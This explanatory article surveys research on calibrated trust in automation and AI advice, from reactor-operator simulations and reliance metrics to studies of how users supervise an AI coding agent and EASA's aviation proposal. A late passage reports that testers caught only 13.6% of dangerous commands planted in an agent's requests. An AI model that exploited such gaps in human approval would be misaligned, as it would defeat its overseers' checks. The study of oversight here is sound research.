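Halden researchers are now studying systemic failures in a simulated small modular reactor, a type of plant that designers often expect to be highly automated. They built a compact laboratory called HAMMSAT for this work, and the current research programme runs until the end of 2026.

In one type of scenario Skraaning describes, a component fails but the automation receives no sign of it and keeps working toward its usual target. If a pipe leaks, for instance, a controller might keep the water level normal by pumping in more water. An operator who watches only the level would see nothing wrong until the pump could no longer keep up. The researchers want to know how such failures affect operators and plant safety, and what would help operators deal with them.

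These scenarios could test calibrated trust better than a sudden shutdown of the automation, which nobody could miss. The operator has to notice that a normal reading no longer means the plant is healthy, so researchers can see whether she checks other readings, such as the flow through the pump.

HAMMSAT tests operators one at a time. This makes it easier to collect data and to tell who noticed what, but a lone operator has no colleague to point out a leak. The results may exaggerate the danger in a control room with a full crew. They could also miss a problem that arises only in crews, if each operator assumes somebody else is watching the pump.

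## Measuring trust in AI systems with the same ideas

Researchers who study AI advice took the idea of calibrated trust from automation research, often with Lee and See's definition. In a typical experiment, an AI system recommends an answer, such as whether a hotel review is fake, and a person decides whether to accept it. The researchers know how often the advice is right, so they can compare people's trust with what the system can do.

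### How experiments measure calibration

*Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) reviewed 96 papers, from the pasteurising-plant experiments to studies of machine-learning classifiers. Most often, researchers gave people systems of different reliability, such as 60% and 90%, and checked whether they trusted the better system more. (Jacovi and colleagues' test for warranted trust also varies the machine's quality.) The comparison shows whether people can tell the systems apart, but they might still trust both too much. Other researchers correlated trust with reliability. That has a similar weakness, because trust can rise and fall with reliability but change too much each time.

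Eighteen papers included a measure of how people relied on the system. Jensen and colleagues, for example, asked participants to find dangerous vehicles in a set of images and let them pass some to an automated aid. Participants earned credit for speed and accuracy, so the researchers could work out the best number to delegate. Delegating 18 images counted as overtrust and delegating 10 as undertrust. This is a definite standard, although people may delegate to save effort rather than because they trust the aid.

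None of the studies took place in the field, few recruited experts, and only two papers concerned medicine.

Many studies of AI advice count how often people follow it. Benk and Sokol (2026) point out in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that researchers have used this count to measure both calibrated trust and appropriate reliance.

### Why the agreement rate is not enough

In this invented example, three people each answer 100 yes-or-no questions with help from an AI that is right 80 times. Each person follows its advice 80 times.

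| | Right advice followed | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice followed | Wrong advice rejected | Agreement rate | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 80 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 80% | 100 |
| Person B | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 | 80% | 68 |
| Person C | 60 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 80% | 60 |

An AI gives correct advice 80% of the time, and three people each follow 80% of its advice. Person A can tell good advice from bad and rejects only the bad, Person B follows advice at the same rate whether it is right or wrong, and Person C rejects only advice that is right. A researcher who compared each person's agreement rate with the AI's accuracy would call all three perfectly calibrated, even though B and C would have done better to follow the AI every time.

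Researchers often define appropriate reliance as following right advice and rejecting wrong advice, which would distinguish these three people. But Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that this definition leads to contradictions. If Person D follows 90% of the right advice and 90% of the wrong, she gets 74 answers right, fewer than the AI's 80, so she seems to rely on it too little. But 18 of her 26 mistakes come from following wrong advice, which the definition counts as relying on it too much. If she couldn't tell which advice was wrong, following it was the sensible choice.

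### Separating two kinds of loss

Guo and colleagues define a person's reliance level as how often she follows the AI when it disagrees with her own initial answer. When the two agree, nobody can tell which she followed. They then compare her results with three standards:

- The baseline is the result of always following the AI or always following herself, whichever is better.
- The benchmark is the best result she could expect by choosing between the AI and herself in each case, using all the information available.
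- The constrained benchmark is the best result she could expect if she followed the AI as often as she actually did, but chose the right cases.

Following the AI too often or too rarely causes reliance loss, which is the gap between the benchmark and the constrained benchmark. Following it in the wrong cases causes discrimination loss, which is the gap between the constrained benchmark and the person's actual result. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the gap between the benchmark and the baseline, which is the most that combining the two sources could add.

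For example, someone disagrees with an AI about 100 photographs, 60 clear and 40 blurred. Each question has a yes-or-no answer, so either she or the AI must be right. The AI is right about 90% of the clear photographs and 30% of the blurred ones. She follows its advice on 50 clear photographs and 20 blurred ones, and can't tell good advice from bad within either group.

| | AI followed on clear photographs (of 60) | AI followed on blurred photographs (of 40) | Expected correct answers |
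|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (always follow the AI) | 60 | 40 | 66 |
| Benchmark | 60 | 0 | 82 |
| Constrained benchmark | 60 | 10 | 78 |
| What she did | 50 | 20 | 66 |

Her reliance loss is 82 − 78 = 4 correct answers, and her discrimination loss is 78 − 66 = 12. Combining the two sources could have added 16 correct answers, so these losses are 25% and 75% of the possible gain. She follows the AI on 70 photographs when 60 would be best, but she mainly needs to learn that the AI is poor at blurred photographs, because a general warning to trust it less would address only the smaller loss.

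Measuring the loss in results also keeps harmless differences in how often people follow the AI from looking serious. If neither the person nor the AI has any useful information, it makes no difference whether she follows the AI 20% or 80% of the time.

Guo and colleagues used the method to reanalyse an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI of similar accuracy. Explaining the AI's advice had not improved the results, and Bansal's group suspected that the explanations made people rely on the AI too much. Guo's group found that people followed the AI more often than was ideal, but that this lowered their performance only slightly. Following it on the wrong questions lowered their performance far more.

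The benchmark is difficult to estimate when every case is different. For their main results, Guo and colleagues assume that an ideal decision-maker could have predicted every outcome in the data, which exaggerates what anyone could achieve. They report that a more cautious estimate supported the same conclusions. Researchers also need to know what each person would have answered without the AI. The method measures reliance, so it can't show whether people relied on the AI because they trusted it.

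### Trust in a skin-cancer classifier

Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, asked 418 people in the UK to judge an AI that looks for skin cancer. Each person saw 15 images with the AI's melanoma score, a score for how dependable that prediction was, and a map of the areas that most influenced the prediction. For each image, they rated their trust in the prediction, its trustworthiness and its accuracy from 0 to 100. The researchers compared these ratings with how well the AI did on the images that person saw.

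Participants received one of five introductions to the AI. One group saw no examples, and three others saw confident predictions, unconfident predictions or one of each. The last group saw one of each and also learned that slightly rotating or blurring an image could greatly change the prediction. This group's calibration differed from that of the group with no examples, but only on some comparisons. Whether the examples were confident or unconfident made no difference. The images people judged mattered more than the introduction.

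The researchers had expected calibration to improve with experience, but found no evidence that it did. That isn't surprising, because they didn't tell participants the correct diagnoses. They also compared each person's average ratings with the AI's overall performance, so the results don't show whether people trusted the AI more when it was right. A participant who, like Pilot A, gave every prediction the same rating could have scored well.

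Ratings of trust and estimates of accuracy were closely correlated (0.87). People may have treated a question about trust as a question about accuracy, in which case their ratings were forecasts of accuracy rather than measures of trust.

Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Calibration*, proposed a game to measure trust, reliance and capability on comparable scales. Players sort shapes on a conveyor belt and can give any share of the work to a robot, which can sort 20%, 50% or 80% of its shapes in time. The belt runs at a speed that lets a player working alone sort 80% of the shapes.

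Even if the scales were comparable, matching percentages would not always mean good reliance. If the player can reliably sort any 80% of the shapes, her best choice is to give the robot the other 20%, whichever version she has.

### Asking people whether their trust is calibrated

*Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* (Rehman, 2026) surveyed 342 AI users in South Korea. Each chose an AI system they had used and rated how well their trust matched its performance and whether they could judge when to trust it. People who trusted their system more also tended to rate themselves as better calibrated (standardised coefficient 0.63).

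Someone who unknowingly trusts a system too much would give the same answers. Rehman acknowledges that people may misjudge their own calibration, and the survey didn't measure how well any of the systems performed. In the Halden study, operators with high trust overestimated their own performance, which is another reason to doubt such self-assessments.

### Tracking the gap during use

Software that detected misplaced trust as it arose could warn people before they acted on it. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a test system around a chatbot for hiring, financial and legal tasks. At each step it calculates:

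gap = estimated trust − estimated trustworthiness

Both estimates run from 0 to 1. The trust estimate depends mainly on whether the user accepts the chatbot's answers, and partly on her ratings. The trustworthiness estimate changes when an observer records something good or bad about an answer, including flaws that the researchers planted. If trust exceeds trustworthiness by more than a threshold of 0.06 to 0.08, depending on the task, the system reports overtrust and warns the user to check the output. If trust is lower than trustworthiness by more than the threshold, the system encourages her to rely on the chatbot.

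Fifteen people used the system for a total of 144 steps. In one legal session, a planted flaw lowered the trustworthiness estimate to 0.492 while the estimate of the user's trust stayed at 0.876, a gap of 0.384. After she rated the flawed answer, the estimate of her trust fell to 0.650 and the gap to 0.158. The system had lowered its trustworthiness estimate before showing her the answer, so it reported severe overtrust before she could have noticed the flaw.

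The trust estimate didn't change in 16 of 25 cases where the chatbot's answers got worse. Warnings had little effect, since the estimate also stayed the same in 21 of the 26 overtrust steps where a warning appeared alone. When the chatbot corrected a flawed answer during overtrust, the gap narrowed all six times. But this is weak evidence that corrections improve calibration, because the system automatically treats a correction as evidence that the chatbot is more trustworthy.

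Ding and colleagues identify several other problems. They took the initial trustworthiness estimate, 0.925, from the chatbot's score on a general knowledge test, so every session began with the system reporting undertrust. Later changes to the estimate were based on the observer's judgement, not on a measurement of the answers' quality. The users also saw the estimates on screen, which could have influenced their ratings. Putting both estimates on a scale from 0 to 1 doesn't solve the units problem, because trust and trustworthiness were estimated from different kinds of evidence.

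### How people supervise AI agents

People may use an AI agent for months, much longer than any of these experiments lasted. An agent carries out a series of actions by itself, such as editing files and running commands. In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of how people supervise its coding agent, Claude Code. According to the technology news site The Decoder, new users let the agent act without approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions' experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of work steps, compared with 5% for new users.

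Experienced users seem to approve fewer actions in advance and step in more often while the agent is working. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an Anthropic text reposted by The Greek Courier, interprets the gradual change as a sign of growing trust. But it adds that Claude Code asks for approval of every action by default, so some users may just be changing the settings to suit their preferences. People who distrust the agent may also stop using it long before their 750th session.

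These figures don't show whether users interrupted the agent when it was making a mistake. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) comes closer by examining both supervision and results in about 400,000 sessions. The agent took about 12 actions per instruction from an expert in the task and about five per instruction from a novice. Evidence such as passing tests confirmed success in 15% of novices' sessions and in 28% to 33% of sessions by users with at least intermediate expertise. Experts may therefore have had good reason to give the agent more to do. But an AI model judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts, so users may have looked more expert in sessions that went well.

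Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests, and that 1,053 paid testers caught only 13.6% of planted dangerous commands and caught fewer in longer sessions. The approval rate alone is weak evidence that people approve actions without checking them, because most requests are probably safe. The test results are better evidence, although the testers weren't risking their own work and Anthropic was arguing for automated checks.

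### Does calibration suit open-ended decisions?

Benk and Sokol argue that researchers apply calibration to decisions it doesn't suit. They distinguish small-world decisions, where the options and possible outcomes are well defined, from large-world decisions, where people don't know all of them and may be unable to find out.

Their example is a hiker who reaches a fork in the trail in thick fog, with a storm approaching. An AI tool correctly tells her that the left path is shorter. She takes it, finds no shelter from the rain, slips and injures her head. The tool's accuracy about the distance doesn't show whether she made a good decision.

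Benk and Sokol say that calibration depends on three assumptions:

- **There is a known right answer.** Researchers can measure which path is shorter and compare the tool's advice with the result. They can't determine in the same way which path will keep the hiker from getting hurt.
- **The standard is stable.** A path's length is unlikely to change, but an AI can change what its user believes or wants. If it persuades the hiker to care more about speed, it also changes the standard for judging its advice.
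- **The decision is fixed.** Calibration treats the decision as a choice between accepting and rejecting the advice. The hiker might do better to wait for the fog to clear, turn back or ask someone more experienced.

They conclude that calibration is useful for well-defined problems but shouldn't be a general standard for AI advice. They want AI tools to also help people clarify their goals and choose how to decide.

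Better formal measures address part of this objection. Guo and colleagues' method doesn't require anyone to know the right answer in advance, as long as researchers can later observe and score the outcome. They could record injuries as well as walking times over many hikes, decide how much each matters, and include waiting as an option.

Benk and Sokol reply that this works only after someone has settled the goals and options, which is often the hardest part. Their reply is strongest when the AI changes what the user wants, because the calculation gives no way to choose between her old preferences and her new ones.

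But an open-ended problem can still depend on information that is clearly right or wrong. The operators at Three Mile Island didn't know what kind of accident they were facing, but the relief valve was either open or shut, so we can say they trusted its indicator light too much. A lawyer can check whether a case cited by an AI exists, even if nobody knows the best strategy for the trial. Some of Ding and colleagues' participants made a similar distinction, accepting incomplete answers to open-ended tasks but not errors where the right answer was clear. Calibration is still useful for these parts of a decision, although getting them right doesn't guarantee that the whole decision is good.

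### What European aviation regulators propose

The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, published a proposal on "AI trustworthiness" on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). EASA says the proposal responds to the EU AI Act and would set detailed specifications for using AI safely in aviation. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal covers AI that assists people and AI that works with them in a team.

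EASA uses "trustworthiness" more broadly than Lee and See do, to include human factors as well as assurance of the AI itself. In a paper for a 2026 meeting of aviation directors, EASA calls for people to have a clear and workable role, including training, responsibility, alerts, and ways to override the system and recover from problems. It adds that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

These principles imply that manufacturers should test people and AI together, because it is hard to show that pilots can override a system without having them try. But the principles are not yet binding. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to the rules for specific areas of aviation.

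Europe's existing rule on cockpit usability for airliners should cover an AI aid with its own display or controls, but it might not cover AI that works in the background, just as it might not have covered MCAS.
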